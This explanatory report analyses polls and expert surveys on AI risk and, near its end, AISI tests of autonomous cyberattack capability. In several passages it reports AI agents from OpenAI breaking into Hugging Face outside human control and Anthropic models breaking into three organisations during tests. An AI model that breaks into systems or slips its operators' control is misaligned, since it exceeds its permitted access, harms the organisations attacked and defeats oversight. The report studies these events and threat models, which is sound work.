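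The argument about distraction extends beyond individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open whether talk of extinction diverts research funding or regulators' attention. Unlike survey respondents, a minister with one bill to draft has to choose between risks.

Comparison with a control group that read nothing is also limited, because reading anything about AI might affect the answers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), an experiment with AI experts, avoided this problem by giving the control group an article to read. Some experts read one of three warnings about advanced technology, while others read a *Wired* article that discussed blocking malicious uses of AI but did not mention existential risk.

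### Is fear a product of ignorance?

In *Are the robots taking over?*, Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024) propose that four things shape how people see AI: how close they are to it, whether they are thinking of AI in general or a specific use, how much they know about it, and how the media frame it. They name a lack of education about AI as one of the greatest drivers of concern about existential risk. They also argue that sensational coverage leads people to overestimate what AI can do, and they recommend public education and better monitoring of AI systems. They base their argument on other people's research and use no dataset of their own.

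Experiments support parts of this account. The Zurich headlines show that media framing has some effect, at least on ratings that people give soon after reading. The German test of the TAI scale, which assigned settings at random, shows that the specific use matters. People found AI less threatening when it detected disease than when it assessed job applicants. But the test had no group that rated AI in general. Hampson and colleagues come closer to comparing specific uses with AI in general. They found that 51% had confidence in "narrow" AI, such as translation tools and spam filters, and that confidence fell when the question used terms like "super intelligence". But those terms refer to more powerful systems as well as more general ones.

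The evidence on closeness and knowledge is correlational, and the two are hard to separate. The Latvian competence scale, for example, combines having heard of AI tools with using them. Kelley and colleagues came close to testing the effect of knowledge in a 2018 pilot survey of 1,300 Americans, which defined AI in one version but not in the other. Answers to the two versions were similar, though a definition teaches people very little.

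Some international results fit the idea that people who know less about AI fear it more. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, report that about half of respondents feel they don't understand AI, and that advanced economies trail emerging ones in AI training and literacy. KPMG's *Canada lagging global peers in AI trust and literacy* (2025), drawing on the same survey of over 48,000 people, ranks Canada 44th of 47 countries for training and literacy and among the lowest for trust. But respondents reported their own knowledge, and confident people may simply report both more knowledge and more trust.

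Ipsos (2026), however, found that people under 35 were the most likely to be nervous about AI (52% on average across 32 countries) and also the most likely to be excited about it (56%). In Latvia, young people rated their own competence highest. If young people elsewhere are also more familiar with AI than older people, familiarity does not make people calm, though it may make them more excited.

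Many well-informed people worry too, which is the strongest objection to the idea that worry comes from ignorance. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction, and they note that leading AI scientists signed a public warning about extinction in May 2023. Hilliard and colleagues quote estimates of the extinction risk of 3% from AI experts and 0.38% from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They take both figures as signs that the threat is low. But a 3% chance of everyone dying is a good reason to worry, and that higher estimate came from the AI experts, who presumably know more about the technology.

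Experts disagree about the risk. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers "Our survey suggests not", based on a University College London team's survey of over 4,000 researchers. Knowing more about AI therefore doesn't reliably make people more or less worried. Lāma and Lastovska describe earlier research in which some knowledgeable users develop "informed skepticism", trusting AI less because they know how it fails. Biały and colleagues conclude that resistance to AI also depends on people's values and their relationship with the institutions using it.

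Researchers could test directly whether ignorance is the main cause of worry by offering a short course on AI to a random half of a sample, then asking everyone about hacking, data and loss of control. If it is, the people who took the course should worry less. But an honest course in late 2026 would have to include the break-in at Hugging Face, which might well make them worry more. Researchers can't estimate the size of that effect from the Zurich headlines, which predate the break-in, or from the imaginary shopping and banking assistants, which did not break into any systems.

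## Whether opinion has changed over time

To find out whether the 2026 break-ins changed people's minds, we need surveys that asked similar people the same question before and after. Few questions about AI and security have been asked this way. Most pollsters began asking about the subject only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and some have changed their wording or their samples since then.

### Before ChatGPT

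The longest record comes from New York Times articles published from 1986 to 2016. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) searched more than 3 million of these articles for paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and found over 8,000. They paid three online workers to read each paragraph and mark the hopes and fears it expressed. One of the fears was humans losing control of powerful AI, with Skynet from the *Terminator* films as an example.

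The share of AI articles in which this fear appeared more than tripled between the 1980s and the end of the period. The Times also wrote much more about AI, especially after 2009, so its readers probably came across the idea far more than three times as often.

However, the trend is based on few articles. The workers found only 231 mentions of losing control in 30 years, fewer than eight a year, and the researchers counted a mention even if only one of the three workers had marked it. When the researchers checked this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, about one in five of the marked paragraphs did not express that concern. At that rate, about 44 of the 231 mentions would be mistakes. Mistakes that were equally common in every decade would not create a trend, but the figure for the 1980s must depend on a handful of articles.

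Newspaper coverage is also a poor measure of public opinion. Fast and Horvitz quote a 2009 article reporting that computer scientists were debating whether to limit their research, but the article doesn't show how many readers shared the scientists' worries. Optimistic articles about AI outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period.

Surveys from shortly before ChatGPT found widespread concern about data and hacking. Kouloukoui, de Marcellis-Warin and Warin (2025), in *Balancing risks and benefits*, surveyed 1,013 people in 2018 and 1,000 in 2021. They report that 87% were concerned about AI's risks to privacy, and the same share about cyberattacks. Only 12% had confidence in the government's handling of cybersecurity, and 13% in its handling of privacy. They describe concern as constant, though samples of this size could miss a change of up to about 3 points.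 Because 87% were already concerned, later events could not have greatly increased the share of these people who were concerned, but could have made them more concerned.

### Three polls on the future of humankind

Reuters and Ipsos have asked Americans at least three times whether AI could put humanity's future at risk. The results are close together, but the published wording and the group of people reported both vary:

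| Field dates | Respondents | What they agreed with | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–15 May 2023 | 4,415 adults | AI could threaten civilisation (press paraphrase) | 61% |
| 13–18 August 2025 | 4,446 adults | AI's "uncontrollable effects" could be "so harmful that it may risk the future of humankind" | 58% |
| 13–18 August 2025 | Registered voters in the same poll | The same statement | About 62% |
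| 30 September–5 October 2026 | Registered voters | AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind (press paraphrase) | 62% |

Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* finds that roughly the same share of voters agreed with the statement in 2025 and 2026. The 4-point difference between the 58% of adults who agreed in 2025 and the 62% of voters who agreed in 2026 is probably not a rise in agreement, because registered voters seem to agree more than other adults do. In the 2025 poll, 75% of respondents said they were registered at their current address. If 62% of them agreed, only about 46% of the rest did, given the overall figure of 58%.

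The fall in agreement among all adults, from 61% in 2023 to 58% in 2025, is also doubtful. Tech Newsday's *Over two-thirds of Americans wary of AI threats* (2023) reports that 22% disagreed in the first poll and 17% were undecided. In the second, 20% disagreed and 20% did not know, according to Ipsos (2025). Among people who took a side, 73% agreed in 2023 and 74% in 2025.

The sampling probably changed as well. The 2025 poll used Ipsos' probability panel. Tech Newsday gives a "credibility interval" for the 2023 poll, which Ipsos normally uses for online samples not drawn at random. The type of panel can greatly affect the results. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) mentions an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% in a probability panel. But careless answers distort rare opinions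 more than common ones. If one respondent in ten answers a yes-or-no question at random, a true 3% becomes about 8%, while a true 60% becomes 59%. The change of panel is therefore unlikely to hide a large shift in this series.

The wording in 2023 is less certain. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) describes respondents as believing both that AI could put "the future of humanity at risk" and that it could "threaten civilization", which may be two paraphrases of one statement. In the 2025 questionnaire, Ipsos labels each item with a code that seems to include the year it first used that group of questions, and the code for this item contains "23". This is weak evidence that the statement has stayed the same, because pollsters do add new items to old groups.

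If it has, the series measures something vaguer than the press reports suggest. If AI threw the economy into chaos, that would be an "uncontrollable effect" even if every AI system did exactly what its operators wanted. Reuters' phrase "get out of control" sounds more like loss of control over the AI systems themselves, and a reader who sees only that phrase may think 62% of voters expect AI systems to disobey people.

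### Opposite changes in the two parties

The total has been stable, but Republicans and Democrats seem to have moved in opposite directions. In May 2023, 70% of people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2020 saw a danger to humanity, compared with 60% of those who had voted for Joe Biden. In August 2025, 65% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans agreed. A candidate's voters and a party's supporters are slightly different groups, and the margin of error on the 2025 gap is about 4 points. Still, the change from a 10-point lead among Trump voters to a 7-point lead among Democrats is too large to be explained by chance.

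YouGov's figures on whether AI will end humanity showed a similar pattern, with liberals becoming more worried after 2023 and conservatives hardly changing. One plausible cause is that Trump, who returned to office in January 2025, has strongly supported AI. This may have made his supporters more relaxed about it and his opponents more suspicious. If so, millions of people could have changed their minds while the total stayed at about 60%, because the two shifts would offset each other.

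### The increase after ChatGPT

The Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation, has the longest regular series. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The results up to 2025 come from Pew Research Center (2025), and Roser gives those for 2026:

| Field dates | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
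|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The question's wording changed after the first poll, in 2021, which began with a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" rather than "artificial intelligence (AI)". Roser finds that the ratio of concerned to excited people rose from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one in 2026. The rise is almost the same when measured from December 2022, after the wording changed, going from 2.5 to one to nearly six to one.

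Almost all of that increase came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, as people were getting to know ChatGPT. Since then the share who are more concerned has stayed between 50% and 52%. The 2-point rise since 2025 could easily be due to chance, because the latest poll, of 3,488 adults, has a margin of error of ±1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026).

Two other series suggest that opinion did get worse during that flat period. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked in April 2025 whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, 44% said more harm and 38% more good. By March 2026 the figures were 55% and 34%. Part of the increase came from a fall in the share with no opinion, from 18% to 11%. But among those with an opinion, the share expecting more harm also rose, from 54% to 62%.

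Napolitan News Service (2025) asked samples of registered voters whether AI programs like ChatGPT are good or bad for America. In June 2023, 35% said good and 34% said bad. By July 2025, 48% said good and 28% said bad, but that December the figures were 41% and 40%. The share answering "bad" rose by 12 points in those five months, well before the break-ins. That rise is hard to explain by chance, since the December poll surveyed about 1,000 voters and had a margin of error of ±3.1 points.

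These results can be consistent with Pew's. Someone who is more concerned than excited in both years stays in the same category in Pew's polls, even if they go from expecting a mixture of good and harm to expecting mostly harm. Worry about work may explain much of the decline in opinion. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70% over the same 11 months. Answers to a general question about AI can therefore change a lot for reasons unrelated to security.

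### Before and after July 2026

Hugging Face disclosed an attack on its systems on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's August report. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests, Anadolu Agency reported. To measure the effect of this news on opinion, a poll must have been run both before and after these dates.

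Pew's June poll was too early to capture any reaction to the news about Hugging Face. The Annenberg Public Policy Center ran two surveys, interviewing 652 people between 16 and 28 June and another 668 between 7 and 19 July. The second was also too early for practical purposes, because only people who answered in its last four days could have heard the news.

Annenberg's results are still a guide to how much opinion moves in an ordinary few months. Of its February and March respondents, 93% took part again, so the researchers could measure changes in individual people's answers. Among these people, the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the US fell by 1.4 points (95% range −5.1 to +2.3), and the share saying the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 3.4 points (−0.3 to +7.1). Neither change is statistically significant.

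Individual answers were less steady than the totals. When the same people were asked in the spring and again in the summer about AI's impact on the US, their two answers had a correlation of 0.64. Some had presumably changed their minds, and others may have been choosing between "somewhat negative" and "equal" without much thought.

Three series have readings on both sides of the disclosures:

| Question | Before | After |
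|---|---|---|
| AI could risk humankind's future (Reuters/Ipsos, voters) | About 62%, August 2025 | 62%, 30 September–5 October 2026 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac, adults) | 55%, 19–23 March 2026 | 53%, 24–27 September 2026 |
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos, adults) | Below 39%, March 2026 | 36% in August and 39% on 17–20 September 2026 |

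Only the third question shows any sign of a rise. The Straits Times reports that September's 39% was the highest since Reuters and Ipsos began asking in March. But that was 3 points above August, and the margin of error on the difference is about 4 points if the two samples were of similar size. Also, if the pollsters asked every month, September's result was the seventh, and it would have had a one-in-seven chance of being the highest even if opinion had not changed.

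YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published after a week of public warnings about AI in September 2026, describes growing worry in Britain. It covers the impact of AI in general, so the increase could reflect worry about jobs or schools as well as security.

Some similar percentages from the autumn come from different questions, so they do not show a trend. Quinnipiac found 38% "very concerned" about AI in both March and September, but the September question was about human survival. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57% of voters said the Trump administration had not taken AI risks seriously enough or at all. EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* reports on the November poll, in which 26% approved. Someone could disapprove because of electricity bills, so these figures do not show whether fear of AI was growing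 or fading after the break-ins.

### Why the figures barely moved

News of AI agents breaking into companies may have changed few minds. The best evidence is Quinnipiac's two polls in 2026, which used the same question and method six months apart. Between them, while the break-ins were in the news, the share expecting more harm than good fell by 2 points. The margin of error on that change is about 4.8 points, so the share is unlikely to have risen by more than about 3 points. It had risen by a point a month in the year before, and at that rate it would have reached about 61% in September.

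Polls in late September could also have missed a reaction that had already faded. The Reuters/Ipsos series on society is some evidence against that, since its figure was lower in August than in September. Even where a figure stayed flat, the news may have had an effect that something else offset, such as people finding AI more useful at work.

People who were already worried may also have become more so. In August 2025, 24% of adults strongly agreed that AI's effects could risk humankind's future and 34% somewhat agreed. If 15% of adults had since moved from "somewhat" to "strongly", the total would still be 58%. Neither series can show whether such a shift happened, because Reuters reports only the combined figure for October 2026 and Quinnipiac's question about harm has no stronger or weaker answers.

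Reuters describes AI as a significant issue in the campaign for the November midterm elections. Voters may have come to care about it more, but candidates had other reasons to talk about it. In the October poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, and data centres were unpopular with people living near them.

The most convincing explanation is that the questions don't fit the event well. None of the three mentions hacking, stolen data or AI agents, so people who now expect an AI agent to get into their hospital's records could still give the same answers as before.

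The statement about humankind's future is especially insensitive to changes in opinion, because agreeing with it means accepting only that AI's effects "could" be so harmful that they "may" risk that future. People who thought this barely possible in 2025 could already agree. If they now think it quite likely, they can show it only by agreeing more strongly.

Pollsters have better questions they could repeat. In August 2025, 67% of adults agreed that AI will have unpredictable consequences that people will ultimately be unable to control, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). This question is closer to loss of control, though it refers to consequences and doesn't mention AI systems acting against anyone's wishes.

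Annenberg's question about AI's impact on "personal privacy and data security" would be a better choice. Annenberg asked it only in the summer survey, when almost nobody could have heard about Hugging Face yet. In that survey, 45% expected a very negative impact and 24% a somewhat negative one. Asking the same people again would show how many had become more worried about their data since the break-ins, including any who had moved from "somewhat" to "very" negative.

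## Experts and the public asked about the same risks

AI researchers are more certain than the German public that criminals will misuse AI, but much less inclined to think that AI will escape human control. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* compares how 119 academics who work on AI and 1,100 members of the German public rated the same 71 statements about the next ten years. Brauner and colleagues used the same public sample for their larger perception map.

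Each person rated a random 15 statements, and the scores are again averages on a scale from −100% to +100%, not percentages of people. In each cell below, the experts' score comes first and the public's second:

| "In 10 years, AI..." | Likelihood | Personal risk | Good or bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | +90.5 / +67.7 | +77.8 / +68.4 | −92.1 / −66.1 |
| supervises our private life | +61.1 / +55.6 | +64.7 / +67.1 | −66.7 / −50.6 |
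| knows my secrets | +52.8 / +18.2 | +41.7 / +46.0 | −50.0 / −45.7 |
| knows everything about me | +34.6 / +43.8 | +74.4 / +60.8 | −62.8 / −47.0 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24.2 / +18.1 | +43.9 / +57.2 | −50.8 / −45.8 |
| considers humans as a threat | −46.7 / −11.6 | +23.3 / +39.3 | −78.3 / −42.8 |
| destroys humanity | −76.0 / −19.8 | +30.7 / +42.3 | −80.8 / −43.4 |

Of all 71 statements, the experts rated criminal misuse as the most likely to happen and the worst if it did. The public leaned towards thinking that loss of control will happen, while the experts leaned towards thinking it will not.

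The experts were calm about a takeover because they did not expect it to happen, not because they thought it would be any less terrible. They rated the destruction of humanity nearly twice as negatively as the public did.

Experts perceive lower risks than the public on average, as the article's summary reports. Across all 71 statements, the experts' personal risk score was +19.3% and the public's was +34.7%. But most of those statements concern topics like art, health care and self-driving cars. On the seven statements in the table, the averages are nearly the same, at +51% for experts and +54% for the public.

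The article also concludes that experts give risk less weight than the public does when they judge whether AI is good or bad. That holds when the researchers compare people, with weights of 0.20 for experts and 0.36 for the public. When they compare statements, the weights are nearly the same, at 0.48 and 0.50. An expert who finds AI risky in general may still like it, but experts seem to rate a particular development lower for being risky about as much as the public does.

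### Who the 119 experts were

The researchers emailed about 450 people, some from their own academic networks and others who had recently published or spoken at AI conferences, and encouraged them to forward the invitation. Of the 139 who started the survey, 119 gave usable answers. Seventy-seven were from Germany and ten from the Netherlands. Half had worked on AI for five years or less. When rating their own expertise, 62 of the 119 did not call themselves experts, with 11 choosing "basic knowledge" and 51 choosing "well-informed".

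The expert group is also small for a survey that divides 71 statements among its respondents. Each statement got about 25 ratings from experts, compared with about 230 from the public. With a typical spread of answers, the margin of error on the gap between the two groups is about 28 points for any one statement. The gaps on loss of control (42 points) and the destruction of humanity (56 points) are well beyond that, but the gaps on private life and on AI knowing everything about people are not.

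The experts also differed from the public in age and sex. Their median age was 36.5, compared with 51 for the public, and 78% of the experts were men. The experts answered in English and the public in German, so some statements may have sounded milder or harsher to one group.

### American experts and American adults

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) used a larger sample of experts and a clearer rule for choosing them. Pew listed everyone who had published or presented at any of 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024 and seemed to live in the United States. The conferences ranged from technical meetings to ones on ethics, business and government. Of the people listed, 1,013 completed the survey between August and October 2024. Two-thirds worked at a college or university, 21% at a private company, and 40% were students.

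Pew put the same questions to 5,410 adults from its probability panel in August 2024:

| | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI is extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans in the next 20 years | 35% | 20% |
| AI is unlikely to do so | 18% | 46% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| AI is more likely to harm than benefit them personally | 43% | 15% |
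| Extremely or very concerned about AI eliminating jobs | 56% | 25% |
| Extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |

The question about major harm is the closest to this subject, but it doesn't mention hacking or control, so a respondent could have been thinking of mass unemployment. The 15-point gap also understates the difference between the groups, because far more experts than adults ruled out major harm. Many adults chose the middle answer, "somewhat likely", or gave no definite answer.

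Pew also asked whether AI will come to think on its own within 20 years. Forty per cent of adults thought it likely, while 48% of experts thought it unlikely. This question does not measure loss of control either, since a system could think for itself and still follow instructions. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face acted outside human control, whether or not what they did counts as thinking.

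The groups were closer on data. In *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) report that six in ten experts were extremely or very concerned about the misuse of people's data, and about two-thirds were that concerned about people using AI to impersonate others. The public was more worried about both. One expert Pew interviewed talked about face scans at airports, and wondered where the data goes and whether a traveller can really refuse, so experts who worry about data misuse aren't necessarily thinking of hackers.

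In both countries, experts and the public are closest on harms that had happened before the surveys, such as crime, surveillance and false information. They differ most on what AI will do to jobs and whether it will one day act for itself. Both surveys took place before the break-ins of 2026, so neither shows what experts think now.

### Technology workers as experts

Two polls for MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation that works mainly for the government, show how much results can depend on who counts as an expert. MITRE's *Harris AI Poll* compared 2,050 American adults with 200 "tech experts", whom it defined as people who work in technology, follow technology news, read technology publications, attend technology conferences and belong to technology associations. They did not have to know how an AI system works, so a network administrator or a sales manager at a technology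 company could qualify.

The poll found these people more willing than the public to embrace regular use of AI, which is unsurprising because it selected them for their interest in technology. It included only 200 of them, so the margin of error is about ±7 points.

In one of its items, people said whether they agreed that "today's AI technologies are safe and secure". A person might think AI is safe because it won't hurt anyone, but not secure because a hacker could get into it. According to PC Gamer's *A new survey finds the public are growing increasingly wary of AI*, 39% of the public agreed in a later poll of 2,063 adults, down 9 percentage points from November 2022. ChatGPT came out between the two polls. In the later poll, 80% worried about the use of AI in cyberattacks and 78% about its use in identity theft, compared with 52% who worried that AI would replace their jobs.

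The German study's experts were most sure of misuse by criminals, which includes the use of AI in cyberattacks. So although people may be naturally wary of things they don't understand, as PC Gamer comments, that is a poor explanation of the 80%.

### What chance experts give to extinction

Unlike these surveys, a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 collected probability estimates. The superforecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the AI experts put it at 3%.

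Other experts have given higher figures. Machine-learning researchers in a survey cited by Hoes and Gilardi gave a median of 5%, for a somewhat broader outcome that includes extinction. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance above 10% within the next decade.

The tournament is now mainly of historical interest because it took place before AI agents could do much. The 0.38% and 3% figures also cover only extinction, so a forecaster who gave either one could still have expected AI-assisted hacking every week.

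### A share of people is not a probability

In The Argument's poll, 27% of American voters said extinction because of AI was likely, while the tournament's AI experts gave it a 3% chance. The ratio of these figures doesn't show how far apart the public and experts are on the risk, because the 27% is a share of voters and the 3% is a probability.

Suppose 100 people each state the chance of a catastrophe:

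| Number of people | Chance each gives |
|---|---|
| 40 | 1% |
| 30 | 5% |
| 20 | 10% |
| 10 | 50% |

If they line up from the lowest estimate to the highest, the two people in the middle both give 5%, so the median is 5%. The mean is

(40 × 1 + 30 × 5 + 20 × 10 + 10 × 50) / 100 = 8.9%.

Yet 60 people give a catastrophe at least a 5% chance, and they might all call themselves concerned. Pollsters could truthfully report that 60% of this group is concerned about a catastrophe, that 30% see at least a one-in-ten chance of it, or that only 10% think it is as likely as not.

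The ten people who answered 50% pull the mean above the median, because their answers make up more than half of the total. If they had answered 90% instead, the mean would rise to 12.9%, but the median would still be 5% and 60 people would still be concerned. Readers who see only the median therefore miss a worried minority, and they can mistake a few people's alarm for everyone's if they see only the mean.

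Readers also can't work out the probability from the share of people concerned. In another group of 100, 60 people might give 5% and the other 40 zero. A poll would again show 60% concerned, and the median would again be 5%, but the mean would be only 3%.

Researchers themselves sometimes confuse shares with probabilities. According to the German article's review of earlier work, one-third of the AI experts in a survey by Müller and Bostrom considered the arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) "bad" or "extremely bad". In Müller and Bostrom's own summary, the experts instead put the chance of such an outcome at about one in three. If every expert had given that answer, none would have thought a bad outcome more likely than not.

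Reading the German likelihood scores as probabilities would be a similar mistake, because the answer options had no probabilities attached. If the scale were shifted to run from 0 to 100, the experts' −76.0% for the destruction of humanity would become 12%. But an expert who thinks the chance is one in a thousand might avoid the lowest option because it sounds too certain, and the next option up would count as 20% on the shifted scale.

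Keeping the two measures separate also resolves some apparent contradictions. The University College London survey that Karanam describes suggested that AI researchers are not concerned about an existential threat, while the median researcher in the other survey gave it a 5% chance. A researcher who puts the chance at 5% but spends her working days on bias in hiring software could fit both descriptions.

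### Why experts disagree

An eightfold difference between superforecasters and AI experts sounds like a clash between two views of the world, but it can arise from fairly ordinary disagreements. Suppose extinction requires four things to happen in turn, and two forecasters judge how likely each one is if the previous ones have happened. The numbers are invented:

| Step | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
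|---|---|---|
| Someone builds AI capable enough to do it | 80% | 60% |
| That AI pursues aims its makers did not intend | 40% | 20% |
| Nobody manages to stop or correct it | 30% | 15% |
| It goes on to kill everyone | 30% | 20% |
| All four | 2.9% | 0.36% |

The two forecasters' estimates differ by at most a factor of two at each step. But the product of one forecaster's estimates is eight times the product of the other's, almost exactly the gap in the tournament.

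Evidence can settle some of these steps sooner than others. Tests can show how capable today's systems are and whether they pursue unintended aims. They can't directly show whether people will be able to correct a much more capable system in 2060, so forecasters have to decide what to compare it with. A forecaster who starts from how often new technologies have wiped out a species like ours will give a very low number, while one who starts from how hard it is to specify what an AI system should do will give a higher one. Neither has a record of successful forecasts about extinction, because superforecasters earn their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years.

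Experts also disagree because their experience differs. Among the experts Pew Research Center surveyed, 23% of women and 12% of men expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over 20 years. The women were also far more worried than the men about the misuse of data. Women in the field are unlikely to know less about AI. They may be more likely to have seen it go wrong for people like them, or they may work on different things, but Pew can't separate these explanations.

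Any figure for "AI experts" averages the answers of the groups the researchers reached, so it also depends on who was invited. People who agree to take part in a tournament about the end of humanity are probably more interested in that subject than the average author of a conference paper. Pew's list of conferences included several on ethics and society, where speakers may think more about surveillance than about rogue agents.

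### Does the public exaggerate the risk?

Hilliard and colleagues write of "mass hysteria" about robots. Their evidence is that almost 34,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. That is a very weak measure of public feeling. The signatories were self-selected and came from all over the world, and even if all of them had been American, they would have made up only about one US adult in 8,000. Calling for a pause is also too moderate a response to suggest hysteria.

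Surveys that asked both groups the same questions are better evidence, and they show that whether the public is more or less worried than experts depends on the risk. The German public thought criminal misuse and AI learning people's secrets were less likely than experts did, so if the experts are right, the public underestimates both problems. But it thought loss of control and extinction were more likely than experts did. Pew also found that the public was more likely than experts to expect "major harm", though that question covers much more than loss of control.

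Calling the public's higher expectations an exaggeration assumes that the experts are right. The German article warns against this, citing research in which experts predicted the future only slightly better than laypeople. Its experts also tended to think AI would not escape human control in the ten years after the survey, but about two years after it, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in doesn't prove the experts wrong, because "can no longer be controlled by humans" suggests a permanent loss of control, and OpenAI regained control of its agents. But a member of the public who answered "will happen" with something like the break-in in mind would have had some justification.

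It is also unclear whether the higher expectations come from knowing less. The same article cites a study by Lee and colleagues (2024) in which people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT saw AI as riskier. AI researchers know more than either group about how the systems work, but their knowledge is mostly about the systems they build, and whether a company will keep its agents contained depends as much on the company as on the agent. Experts and the public have similar doubts about the companies. Pew found that 55% of experts and 59% of adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

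Sex explains very little of the gap between Pew's experts and the public. Men are less worried about AI than women, and three-quarters of the experts were men. If half of them had been women, about 17.5% of the experts would have been more concerned than excited, rather than 15%. The figure for the public was 51%.

Non-response is harder to rule out. Only 12% of the people on Pew's list of experts completed the survey, and 6,850 never opened it. If the true share of experts who think major harm likely were 35%, the same as the public's, about 37% of those who did not answer would have to think so, compared with 20% of those who did. Such a large difference between the two groups would be odd, but there is no way to check. The people who answered may also differ from AI experts in general by age or sex. Pew did not weight their answers because nobody has reliable figures for the whole profession.

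The public sample has a similar weakness. Only 3% of the people Pew tried to recruit ended up in the survey, counting those who refused to join the panel or dropped out of it. But Pew could at least weight the public's answers to match the known make-up of the population.

### Do experts with a stake in AI understate the risk?

People who make their living from AI have a reason to view it favourably. In Pew's survey, 76% of experts expected AI to benefit them personally more than harm them, compared with 24% of the public. If this self-interest biases their judgement of the risks, experts at AI companies should be noticeably less worried than experts at universities, who have less money at stake.

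They are, but only a little:

| | Company experts | University experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 12% | 15% | 51% |
| Expect a negative impact on the US over 20 years | 10% | 17% | 35% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 39% | 60% | 59% |

The 3-point difference on concern could easily be due to chance, since only about 200 of the experts worked at companies, but the 7-point difference on negative impact probably isn't. University experts are still much closer to company experts than to the public on both questions. Working for a company seems to make a real difference only to what experts think of companies, and on that question university experts and the public give almost the same answer.

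This comparison tests only one kind of stake. A professor who has spent 20 years on machine learning would not want to conclude that the work was a mistake, and many of the students in the sample presumably hope to work for the companies. Comparing people in the field with each other will not reveal any reason for optimism that they all share.

The German study gives another way to check whether experts were protecting their field, because its experts rated many unwelcome developments as well as pleasant ones. Experts protecting their field should have played down its failures in general, but these experts gave a likelihood of +66.7% to AI that "prefers certain groups of people", while the public gave it +13.0%. AI's makers are at least partly responsible for that fault, so the experts were probably not mainly defending their own work. Their high rating for criminal misuse is weaker evidence,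 since researchers can blame criminals for that.

A stake can also give experts a reason to emphasize the risks. A company that sells protection against AI risks gains from worry about them, and a researcher who studies those risks needs other people to think them important. Hilliard and one co-author work for Holistic AI, a company that helps businesses manage the risks of AI. Their article calls fear of a takeover overblown but recommends more monitoring and assurance of AI systems. A company in that business benefits when customers worry enough to buy help, but not so much that they stop using AI. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but it shows how hard it is to predict someone's view of the risks from their employer.

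The samples probably miss some of the most worried experts because the researchers found their experts mainly through recent papers and conferences, and so mostly reached people who still work on AI. The researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 over the danger to humanity will drop out of lists like these if he stops publishing. The lists also leave out people who decided early that AI was overrated and moved to other work. They may think talk of a takeover is silly. A survey could reach both groups by tracing the people who wrote conference papers ten years ago, including those who have left the field.

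## What tests and real incidents tell the experts

Experts can now judge some of AI's dangers from test results and incident reports instead of from expectation alone. The evidence is strongest on hacking.

### What AI systems can break into

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, builds simulated company networks and sets AI agents to attack them. Taking over one network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that a newer version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second network, which no earlier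 model had done, in 3 of 10.

The rise from 3 to 6 could be luck, since two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But a small gain in reliability at each step makes a long attack much more likely to succeed. If every step had the same chance of success and a single failure ended the attempt, a model would need to get about 96% of the steps right to finish three times in ten, and about 98% to finish six times in ten. Real attempts require less reliability because a model can retry a failed step.

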